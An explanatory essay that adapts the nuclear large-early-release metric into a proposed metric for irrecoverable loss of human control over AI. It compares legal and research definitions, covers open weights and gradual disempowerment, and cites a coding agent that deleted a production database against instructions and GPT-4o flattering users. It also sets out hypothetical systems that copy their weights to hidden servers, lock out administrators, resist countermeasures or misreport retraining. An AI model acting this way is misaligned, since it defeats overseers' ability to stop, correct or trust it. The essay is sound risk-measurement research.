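# Irrecoverable loss of human control over an AI system as a risk metric

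## What does a large early release measure, and what is its counterpart in AI?

Irrecoverable loss of control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the state in which nothing people could do, within a stated time and at a stated cost, would stop the system, change its behavior or confine what it can affect. A developer or regulator could use the estimated frequency of this loss as a risk metric and limit it without having to estimate the deaths or other lasting harm that might follow. Nuclear regulators already work this way. They judge a reactor partly by how often it would release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby could evacuate, and they take a low frequency as good evidence that the risk of death is also low.

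No published framework appears to propose an AI counterpart to the nuclear measure of large early release. The nuclear measure has fifty years of documents behind it, but an AI counterpart has to be constructed by analogy. Seeing where that analogy holds and where it fails requires a fairly close look at the nuclear original.

### Event trees and end states

The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped, so it needs constant cooling. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and breaks up, which engineers call core damage. Radioactive material then escapes from the fuel, but at most plants it still has to get past the containment, the thick and nearly airtight building around the reactor. A large amount reaches the open air only if the containment also fails or a leaking pipe lets the material bypass it. People who receive a high enough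 dose die, some within weeks and others of cancer decades later.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the frequency of chains like this one. The analyst picks a starting event, such as the loss of the outside electricity supply, and asks which piece of equipment or human action the plant needs next. That equipment or action either works or fails, so the path splits in two. Repeating this step produces a branching diagram called an event tree. Each branch stops at an end state, an outcome the analyst does not follow further, such as "core cooled" or "core damaged, containment intact". The frequency of a branch is the frequency of the starting event multiplied by the probability of each success or failure along the branch. The frequency of an end state is the sum of the frequencies of all the branches that stop there.

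To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a plant loses outside power once in twenty years, its emergency generators fail to start in one case out of a thousand, and in one out of ten of those cases nobody restores power in time. Core damage by this route then has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, which is once in 200,000 years of running one reactor. Each of these probabilities depends on what came before. A flood that brings down the power lines may also disable the generators, so an analyst who took the one in a thousand from dry-weather tests would get a core damage frequency that is far too low. *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, includes a real tree of this kind for a blackout at Surry, a plant in Virginia.

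The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) divides a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) into four steps. The analyst calculates the likelihood of every accident sequence that leads to core damage, determines whether the containment fails, calculates how much radioactive material escapes, and calculates the effects on the surrounding population. Each step takes longer than the one before and gives less certain results. A study that stops at core damage or at a large early release can still count as a PRA under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), provided it gives the scenarios and their frequencies and meets certain technical standards.

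### What "large" and "early" each contribute

Large early release frequency (LERF) is the number of times per reactor-year that a plant would release a large amount of radioactivity before the public could be protected. flexRISK, an Austrian research project on nuclear risk, defines a large release as one that sends airborne fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) into the environment quickly and "unscrubbed", meaning that no water or filter has removed them. It defines an early release as one that happens before the emergency response outside the plant has taken effect.

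The metric counts only large releases because early death from radiation has a threshold. In the NRC's models, the chance of early death is zero below a certain dose to the bone marrow or another vital organ, so a small release causes no early deaths. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), an official NRC history, describes the agency's attempts to define "large". In 1986 the Commission suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. Its staff tried out definitions until 1993. They then concluded that at such a low frequency any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the Commission let them stop trying.

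Adding the word "early" rescued the idea. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, introduced LERF in 1995 and defined "early" partly by time, requiring the containment to fail no later than four hours after the molten core broke through the reactor vessel. The NRC's feasibility study instead treats a release as early if it happens before an effective evacuation and late if it happens after one, regardless of when the vessel breaks. The same release from the same reactor can therefore count on one day and not on another, depending on how far the evacuation has progressed. LERF is interesting for AI because it depends on both how fast an accident develops and how fast people respond.

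The measure also leaves out long-term harm. A large release over an empty town kills few people promptly, but it can cause cancers later and make land unusable for decades. The American safety goals cover only health. In 1997, NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land can be a major harm to society. They raised the matter again in 2000 and after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but the Commission never added a goal for land contamination.

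### Working back from deaths to releases

The limit on LERF comes from a judgement about how much risk a neighbour of a nuclear plant should have to bear. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pressed for numerical goals, and in 1986 the Commission adopted two. The first concerns prompt death. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The NRC puts that other risk at about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in 2,000, which gives

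0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

To get from this figure to a limit on releases, an analyst needs the chance that a neighbour dies given that a release has happened. The total risk is a sum over accident sequences, each contributing its frequency multiplied by that chance. The NRC simplifies the sum by assuming that a single sequence dominates it and that this sequence is the worst one, with a big hole in the containment, no scrubbing and no evacuation. In the assessment of Surry, the chance of prompt death within a mile in such a case was about 3 × 10⁻², or 3%. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, sets out the division:

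5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 3 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year,

which rounds down to 10⁻⁵, one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years. The NRC's own version runs in the other direction. It starts from 10⁻⁵, multiplies by 3 × 10⁻² and arrives at 3 × 10⁻⁷, a little over half of the tolerable risk. Its purpose is to show that a convenient round number is strict enough.

Each input to this calculation is less certain than it looks. The accident rate rests on figures from the 1970s, when car crashes made up about half of the total. By 2022 the rate had risen to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, mostly because of drug overdoses, and it is unclear whether overdoses belong among the accidents to which people are "generally exposed". The 3% comes from one plant, Surry, where it is the highest value for any early release, but White points out that the sequence behind it accounts for only 8% of the plant's risk of early death.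 The most frequent release among the main contributors would kill a given neighbour with a probability of about 0.4%. White's figures add up to a total early-death risk at Surry of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, roughly one-thirtieth of the goal. The limit therefore errs on the side of caution for a plant like Surry, as a regulator would want.

Two related figures cover earlier steps in an accident. The first is for core damage, which should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴). This frequency stands in for the second of the 1986 goals, the one on cancer, and is derived the same way. 0.1% of an annual cancer death rate of 2 × 10⁻³ is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing that by a worst-case chance of fatal cancer of 4 × 10⁻³ gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is again rounded down. The second figure is the conditional containment failure probability, the chance that the containment fails or is bypassed once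 the core is damaged, which should stay below 0.1. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁵, the same as the limit on LERF, although the containment figure also covers failures that come after an evacuation. The advisory committee liked the pair because it keeps a designer from protecting the core extremely well and then settling for a marginal containment. The NRC approved the 0.1 figure for new designs in 1990, and in 2012 it decided to stop using it for a new reactor once the operator has loaded the fuel.

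None of these numbers is a legal limit. The NRC's 2018 guide uses them as indicative values for judging changes to a plant, with deliberately imprecise boundaries.

### Why regulators settled for a stand-in

Operators often ask to change something at a plant, and redoing all four steps for every request would take far too long. Analysts can stop early by using a surrogate metric, which is the frequency of an intermediate event used in place of the harm itself. This also removes the weather and the number of people downwind from the calculation, so the result depends mostly on the plant.

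The advisory committee listed criteria for a good surrogate that would apply to AI almost unchanged. The surrogate should agree with the goal above it without being so strict that it amounts to a new policy, a test that the abandoned definition of a large release failed. It should also be simpler than that goal, give grounds for believing that the goal is met, apply broadly, make sense to the public and fit the way analysts already work.

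In its feasibility study, however, the NRC explains that it could define these surrogates only because researchers had already studied severe accidents at length and had carried many assessments of existing reactors all the way to deaths. The result holds for the kind of reactor analyzed, a large one cooled by ordinary water, in this case with a thermal output of 2,441 megawatts and a matching stock of radioactive material and emergency plan. A microreactor of 5 megawatts would hold a stock several orders of magnitude smaller. Gas-cooled reactors would release different amounts at different times, and the NRC warned in 2007 that the existing limits might not suit them. The agency has since issued a licensing rule for advanced reactors, the subject of the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Under that rule, applicants propose their own risk metrics, according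 to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). If a limit set for one type of reactor can't safely be applied to another, nobody should expect 10⁻⁵ to apply to AI, though the method of choosing a point partway along the chain might.

### The same chain for an AI system

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does what they want. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows. Each running copy is called an instance. An AI system in everyday use is usually many instances running at once, together with the software around them and any accounts, tools and permissions people have given them.

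People who want such a system to behave differently can halt it, retrain it or contain it. Halting it means ending the running instances or cutting the power to the computers. Retraining it alters the weights, and so the behaviour of every instance that runs on the new version. Containing it means limiting its access to networks, passwords and machines where a copy could start. These actions back one another up to some extent, much as the barriers in a reactor do. Halting every known instance achieves little if a copy of the weights is running elsewhere, and retraining does nothing to a copy that the developer doesn't hold.

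Laid next to the reactor, the chain looks like this.

| Stage | Water-cooled reactor | US guideline, per reactor-year | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting event | A pipe breaks or outside power fails | None | Training produces aims that the developer did not intend |
| Hazard forms inside the barriers | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ | The developer puts the system into use (misaligned deployment) |
| Barriers fail | The containment fails or something bypasses it | 0.1, given core damage | Attempts to halt, retrain or contain the system fail |
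| Too late to respond | Large early release | 10⁻⁵ | Irrecoverable loss of control |
| Exposure | Radiation doses to people nearby | None | The system acts with nobody able to stop it |
| Ultimate harm | Prompt deaths | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (risk to one person) | Deaths or other lasting harm on a large scale |

The last column is a construction, and it has no numbers because nobody has derived any. Whether there could be limits, and per what unit of exposure, is a separate problem. The column also follows only one route. A thief who copies the weights could start the chain even if the system had no unintended aims, just as an earthquake can start a reactor accident. The analogy is most natural in the fourth row. Loss of control becomes irrecoverable when events move faster than people can respond, and "early" describes the same kind of race. How much time those people would have is a separate, hard question.

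*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to this table, but it adapts PRA itself from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors using the method trace pathways from the features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, to harm to society. They place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. The method estimates risk at the far end of the chain, where nuclear regulators found the calculation slowest and least certain.

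### Where the comparison is weakest

A radioactive cloud thins out and decays as it travels. It cannot contain more radioactive material than the core did, and it does not react to countermeasures. An AI system outside human control might grow by starting more instances than it had when control failed, and it could respond to each countermeasure by trying something else. Or it might do very little harm. The harm from a radioactive release depends on physics and on where people are, which is why one well-studied plant, Surry, could supply a usable 3%. AI has no comparable case to supply that figure, because the harm would depend on what the system did after control was lost. The AI metric would be simple and easy to explain, as the advisory committee's list asks, but no one could yet show that meeting the metric keeps the ultimate harm within bounds.

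Adaptation also causes problems earlier in the chain. An event tree contains only the branches that the analyst has thought of, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI systems can generate failure paths that such diagrams miss. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs. Adaptation can make the probabilities wrong too. An emergency generator fails at much the same rate whether or not the containment is sound, but a capable AI system working against its operators might look for the weakest of the three controls, or disable two of them before anyone tries the third. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then give far too low a probability that all three fail.

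Nuclear regulators have also had to consider intelligent opponents, in the form of saboteurs. The 1986 policy left sabotage out of the risk calculations. When the NRC staff outlined security standards for future reactors in 2007, they wrote that the frequency of attacks was unknown and used a qualitative scale instead. They did propose calculating the probability of deaths given that an attack had happened and had done a certain amount of damage. An AI metric could start the same way, by assuming that a system is already working against its operators and estimating how often they would fail to regain control. That would cover the third and fourth rows of the table but leave the frequency of the first two unestimated.

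## When has control over an AI system been lost for good?

To estimate how often people would fail to regain control of an AI system, an analyst has to define failure. In 2025, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for its user, wiped the entire production database behind a live service despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, discuss the case in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and note that regaining control was simple. Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Existing definitions differ mainly on whether the failure has to be hard to reverse and whether it has to hurt anyone.

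### Definitions that include reversible failures

The broadest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which makes a "loss-of-control scenario", including acting contrary to instructions, going beyond the scope that designers or operators intended, and subverting a shutdown mechanism. A behaviour counts whether or not people can put things right afterwards. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French. The bill would also have the Department of Energy collect data on how likely such incidents are for a given system. If wrong-language replies and disabled shutdown mechanisms were counted together, the measured frequency would mostly reflect the replies.

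The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines the risk more narrowly, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities seems to be enough, and "reliably" sets a high bar for still having them. The coding agent's user could not reliably direct it, so the wiped database qualifies on a literal reading. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and deleting one database hardly has such an impact.

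*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. People might still recover from such a failure. The word "adequately" is open to interpretation, and the paper notes that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition.

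### Definitions that turn on harm or on the difficulty of recovery

California's law on advanced AI models, Senate Bill 53, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA). Developers must report a loss of control to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it caused death or bodily injury. This duty would mostly not cover a model that escaped without hurting anyone, although the developer would have to report it if the model had used deception in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intermediate metric is meant to capture escapes that hurt nobody.

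*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert undesired outcomes. Elsewhere it refers to reverting the *system* to a previous safe state. The database case could count as a loss of control under one version but not the other, because without a backup nobody could have reverted the outcome, but the user could still have switched off the agent. At level 5, the highest on the paper's warning scale of 0 to 5, corrective measures no longer work and there is harm at scale, so it is unclear where a harmless but unstoppable system would go.

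The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, reserves the term "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It excludes the unintended behaviour of present-day systems. The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control", which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, still uses. The difference matters because whether a path is clear depends on what people know at the time, and they may later find one, whereas whether recovery is impossible depends on the facts, including those not yet discovered. The new wording also covers cases where recovery is possible but "extremely costly", though it puts no figure on that phrase. The Singapore text includes people passively ceding control, which the 2026 report leaves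 out.

Applied to the wiped database, the definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | Can a reversible failure count? | Must there be harm? | Does the wiped database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | No, for six of the seven behaviours | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | No | Yes, read literally |
| Somani and colleagues | Yes | Potentially catastrophic consequences | Doubtful |
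| California's SB 53 (reporting duty) | Yes | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Unclear | Undesired outcomes | Perhaps, if nobody could restore the data |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Only if reversing it is extremely costly | No | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Only if no clear path back exists | No | No |

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues concluded that comparing definitions would not produce a common one. Looking to other industries did not help either, because even within the nuclear sector "loss of control" can mean a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source. The team turned instead to the scenarios people worry about with AI.

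The team reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that narrate how an outcome comes about or argue for it in detail. Most of the works never use the phrase "loss of control", so the team kept a scenario if it could reasonably fall under at least one of four definitions: those in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 edition of the international report and the earlier Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 gave enough detail to estimate an economic cost. For six of these, the team found a published estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other six it made rough calculations.

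Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. The others are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. The estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The team plotted the scenarios by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) and drew two boundaries. The lower boundary, about $1.4 billion, is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. The team found no numerical definition for it, so its position on the graph is illustrative.

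The boundaries separate three degrees. Deviation is limited harm that people can easily stop, such as the wiped database or a purchase by an OpenAI agent whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost, and covers eight of the 12 scenarios. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, and covers the four extinctions. Because no scenario fell below the lower boundary, the team infers that "loss of control" does not refer to small mishaps. That may be right, but small mishaps could also be missing because people seldom write detailed scenarios about them.

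The scheme helps keep everyday failures out of a discussion about disasters, but it cannot supply an intermediate metric, because its strict degree is the ultimate harm that such a metric is meant to stand in for. The bounded degree doesn't work either, because people can still contain the system. A system that nobody can stop but that has killed few people, or none, doesn't clearly fit anywhere in the scheme. Stix and colleagues nearly make this point in a footnote, where they suggest that for the extinction scenarios it might make sense to record the event just before extinction, but they leave the idea to later research.

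### What an operational definition has to fix

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject often don't say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, even quite modest AI systems can cause people to lose control, and the potential for this has existed for a long time, so the definition is too broad to single out a rare and grave event. But they also usefully observe that one group may have lost control while another has not, and that people can lose control at a low level while keeping it at higher ones. A workable definition therefore has to specify whose control counts and which system is meant, which could be a single running copy or every copy of the weights.

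A definition of irrecoverable loss of control has to list the actions open to the people trying to regain it. They can do much more if they may cut the power to whole data centres than if they have only the developer's own controls. The definition also needs a deadline, because a system that people could stop only ten years from now is, for most practical purposes, already out of control. It needs a limit on the resources that recovery may use and the damage that it may do. Finally, it has to specify who judges whether recovery would fail and how sure they must be.

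None of the definitions above fixes all six. The following one is a new construction and comes from none of these sources.

> People have irrecoverably lost control of system S at time t if group P has no plan that uses only actions in A, costs at most C, and has at least a probability p of halting, retraining or containing S by time t + D.

A plan may combine several actions and change course as events unfold. Let R(t) be the chance that the best permitted plan succeeds, in the judgement of independent reviewers who have the evidence available at time t. The condition is then

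R(t) < p.

Suppose a regulator sets the deadline D at 90 days, the ceiling C at $10 billion and the standard p at 0.05. These values are invented. A longer deadline, a higher ceiling or a larger group can only raise R(t), so each would make fewer cases count as irrecoverable loss without making any system safer. For that reason, developers should not be the ones to choose them.

### The definition applied to two cases

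In the database case, the system is the agent that was doing the work, and the people are its user and the company that supplied it. They could end the session or withdraw the agent's access within minutes and at almost no cost, so R(t) was close to 1 and they had not irrecoverably lost control. That would be true even if the data could never be recovered. Permanent damage doesn't imply permanent loss of control, and a metric that treated them as the same would count every destructive mistake as an irrecoverable loss of control.

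In a harder, hypothetical case, an AI system has copied its weights to rented computers in several countries under false names. Its developer has traced 40 copies and doesn't know how many others exist. The system, S, has to include every copy. If it included only what runs on the developer's own machines, the developer could halt it at will, and control would not count as lost despite the copies elsewhere.

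Suppose the reviewers give the developer, working alone, a 1% chance of stopping every copy within 90 days. If cloud companies and governments join the search, the chance rises to 30%. Shutting down most of the world's large data centres for a month would raise it to 70%, but would cost far more than $10 billion, so that plan is not permitted. The loss is therefore irrecoverable if the group P is the developer alone (R(t) = 0.01), but not if P also includes the cloud companies and governments (R(t) = 0.30), even though their search will probably fail. Because the classification depends on choices like this, a frequency reported without its six settings would mean very little.

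### Judging finality in advance

Judging whether a loss of control is irrecoverable requires a prediction, and people can err in either direction. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and nobody has a clear path to regaining control. People take the systems offline anyway and slowly recover despite the AI's resistance. Suppose reviewers had put R(t) at 0.03 on the first day. They might have overlooked an available plan, or their estimate might have been right, since things with a 3% chance sometimes happen. We can't tell which from a single case.

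The opposite mistake is to believe that control is recoverable when it has already been lost for good, perhaps because of a copy that nobody knows about. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can happen gradually and unnoticed, and that the moment it happens may be hard to pinpoint, especially beforehand. Reviewers using the evidence available at the time might keep R(t) well above p for weeks after the last workable plan had disappeared. People who declare control lost too early may give up a search that would have worked or accept extreme measures they did not need, while those who declare it too late may lose the time in which such measures could still have helped.

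Another option is to define the state by its eventual outcome, so that people irrecoverably lost control at time t if they never got it back. No one could ever confirm such a loss, because control might still return later. Adding a deadline solves that problem, but the answer still comes too late for the people who have to respond. If the escaped copies stop because the money for their computers runs out, the outcome definition records no irrecoverable loss, even though no human action worked. A definition based on the means people had at time t would still record one, just as a release from a reactor counts as large and early even if the wind blows it out to sea. The outcome definition also counts cases where people had a workable plan to regain control but did not use it.

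For a risk metric, which concerns many possible incidents, an analyst can compare the two numerically. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 1,000 developer-years (a developer-year is one AI developer operating for one year) would produce one state in which R is 0.02 and ten in which R is 0.30. With p at 0.05, the definition by present means counts one loss. The expected number of cases in which people fail to recover by the deadline, even if they always carry out the best plan, is

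1 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.70 = 7.98.

The count by present means would thus miss about seven in eight failures. Raising p to 0.5 would bring the count to 11, and people would on average recover from about three of those. That errs on the side of caution, as the nuclear limit does, but it strains the word "irrecoverable" to cover a state with a 30% chance of recovery. An analyst could instead use a low p in a live emergency, where telling people that control has gone for good is a drastic step, and use the expected number of failures by the deadline for a long-run frequency. Both depend on R, and reviewers have no past losses of this kind to check their estimates of R against.

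## Control over what: one running copy, the weights, the developer or society?

Any estimate of R(t), the chance that the best permitted plan succeeds, depends on what people are trying to regain control of. It could be a single running copy, the weights behind it, the organisation that built it, or the direction of their society. Losing control of one of these doesn't mean losing control of the others.

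### From one instance to a whole society

Somebody can regain control of one instance by ending its process or withdrawing its passwords and permissions. The user, the company that supplies the agent and the cloud company that owns the computer can usually do this. An instance always runs on particular hardware, so people lose control of it for good only if none of them can find or reach that hardware before the deadline. For example, a bookkeeping agent might move to a server that it rented under a false name. Its user couldn't log in, but the cloud company could switch off the machine if it worked out which customer was an AI system. Cloud companies would have a reason to look for escaped AI systems if they were legally liable for those on their hardware. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wants them to be liable, according to a briefing that the House of Lords Library prepared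 for a debate in January 2026.

Stopping an instance leaves the weights untouched. To regain control of the weights, people have to delete every copy or keep the remaining ones away from hardware that could run them. A developer can do this alone if all the copies are on machines it controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Theft would also put weights out of a developer's reach, although there was no confirmed public case by December 2025, according to the *International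 AI Safety Report 2026*. Control over the weights is irrecoverable once a usable copy exists that nobody in group P can delete or keep away from suitable hardware in time.

A developer might also keep every copy in its own building and still be unable to govern what the copies do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety-engineering method that treats an organisation as a control loop. Sensors report what is happening, a controller decides what to do, and actuators carry out the decision. Any of these can fail, and the loop can fail even when every part works as intended. Developers already use AI systems for major parts of their safety work and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If the systems that write a developer's code also review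 it and draft the reports that managers read, an order to retrain them might be reported as done when nothing had changed. This need not involve deception. The Lords briefing mentions decisions too fast or complex to oversee, misplaced trust in automation, and competition that pushes companies to automate more than they can supervise.

Recovery would then mean rebuilding the loop without the suspect systems, using outside auditors, clean backups and perhaps new managers. The board, a court or a regulator could order this. Control at this level is gone for good if, within the time and cost allowed, none of them can get such an order carried out and check that it was.

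For a society, recovery means changing course. A parliament might bar AI from some role, for example, and companies and public agencies would have to give the work back to people. The test has to be whether institutions can make and enforce decisions about AI, because there is no single system to halt, retrain or contain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. Both conditions could hold while people remain numerous and prosperous. A parliament might still vote on every budget, for instance, when nobody in the country is able to draw up a different one.

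Three invented cases show how the levels come apart. "Kept" means that someone, not necessarily the developer, can still act in time.

| Case | Instance | Weights | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user stops a rogue agent, but copies of its weights remain on unknown machines | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| AI overseers mislead a developer whose copies are all in one data centre, and the government can cut the power | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
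| Every AI system has a working off switch, but no institution can get more than a few of them used | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |

In the last case, any bank can turn off its own system, but it will lose customers to banks that don't, and no authority can make them all stop together. Whether such dependence should count as a loss of control is a separate question.

### Openly released weights

Read literally, the definition counts every open-weight release as an irrecoverable loss. If P is the developer and S is every copy, R(t) falls to almost zero within hours of publication. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Adding governments to P barely raises R(t). Yet developers regularly publish weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits may outweigh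 the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

Part of the difficulty is that having someone able to stop each copy is easily confused with having one party able to stop them all. Publishing the weights immediately ends the second kind of control, but the first usually remains because each copy runs on a machine whose owner can turn it off. A regulator could therefore count a loss only when a copy is running that nobody can stop. That would exclude ordinary releases, but it would also ignore a dangerous published model until a copy got loose, when it would be too late to withdraw the rest. Exempting deliberate releases would be worse, because the metric would then count the theft of a harmless model but not the publication of a dangerous one.

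The nuclear metric suggests a better repair. It counts only large releases, and the AI definition needs its own equivalent of "large". Let h(S, t) be the greatest harm that system S could do, at time t, if nobody stopped it. An irrecoverable loss then counts only if

R(t) < p and h(S, t) ≥ H,

where H is a floor that the regulator sets. Like the rest of the definition, this is a new construction. It concerns what a system could do, so the analyst has to measure capabilities but doesn't have to forecast how the system will behave.

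For published weights, the relevant capabilities are those of the most dangerous version anyone could make from them. People have retrained thousands of published text models to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining will undo the safeguards of any model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to test what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights. It cites research in which models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge regained it after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples.

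The floor H can miss risks that grow after a model's release. People may find better ways to retrain a published model or connect it to new tools, which would increase the harm it could do. A model that was below H when its developer published it could cross the line three years later, and control would then have been irrecoverably lost without anyone doing anything that day. Tse and colleagues allow for models that turn out to be too dangerous after release, but write that only measures elsewhere in society can help by then. They also let the threshold depend on how well society can absorb harm, so weights that were acceptable one year could become unacceptable the next.

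Small increases can also add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator ignores any release that adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster from existing models. Ten releases that each add 0.2 points would all pass, though together they add two points. Tse and colleagues and the international report warn about this. Keeping H fixed across releases largely avoids the problem. A regulator could also keep a register of published models below H and retest the strongest as tools improve.

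Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Their co-author Z.AI is a Chinese developer that publishes weights, so it has a stake in that judgement. Although the judgement may be right about how often people would lose control of systems, it is much less convincing about recovery, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but not a published one. Somani and colleagues add that early signs of trouble are harder to detect in open models, which people can use and modify with little oversight.

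### Can a slow decline count as an event?

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes gradual disempowerment, a loss of control at the level of society that has no obvious starting point and would not require any AI system to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because states and companies need human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, institutions need people less, and people's votes and purchases may lose influence too. Institutions that already serve people imperfectly could serve them worse, because AI would make those institutions better at pursuing the wrong ends. Changes in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another until the loss of human influence was "effectively irreversible".

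*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay written as rough notes, accepts much of this argument but doubts its conclusion. Wages might disappear, but people would still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. This suggests that a few people would become extremely powerful, not that nobody would be in charge. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers unless the AI was misaligned, and they would have every reason to cooperate before they lost power themselves. The essay guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond.

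In *Also very rough response*, an online discussion of the essay, a co-author of *Position* answers that people can keep formal power while losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how much is collected or what it is spent on. Another participant objects that kings did not lose their power smoothly, since the English beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II. Whichever of them is right, the example is useful for the metric because several steps in the decline of royal power have exact dates, yet it was hard to tell at the time whether a loss was permanent. Anyone who declared royal power gone for good when Charles died in 1649 would have been proved wrong eleven years later, when his son took the throne.

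Jedlička (2026) similarly argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts such as *Position* include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse the process. He expects organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and he expects outcomes to differ between the United States, Europe and China. If he is right, society's R(t) could rise again after falling. But he concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, so their revolt is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

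A gradual loss of control can still be counted as an event if the event is defined as the first time R(t) falls below p, but the date is hard to determine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that society's chance of changing course by the deadline starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.01 a year until it reaches zero, and that p is 0.05. The chance reaches 0.05 after 25 years. Reviewers whose estimates were always 0.10 too low would declare the loss ten years early, while those whose estimates were always 0.10 too high would never declare it, because their estimates would never drop below 0.10. Reviewers would also have to agree on which forms of influence matter and whose, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as partly a value judgement.

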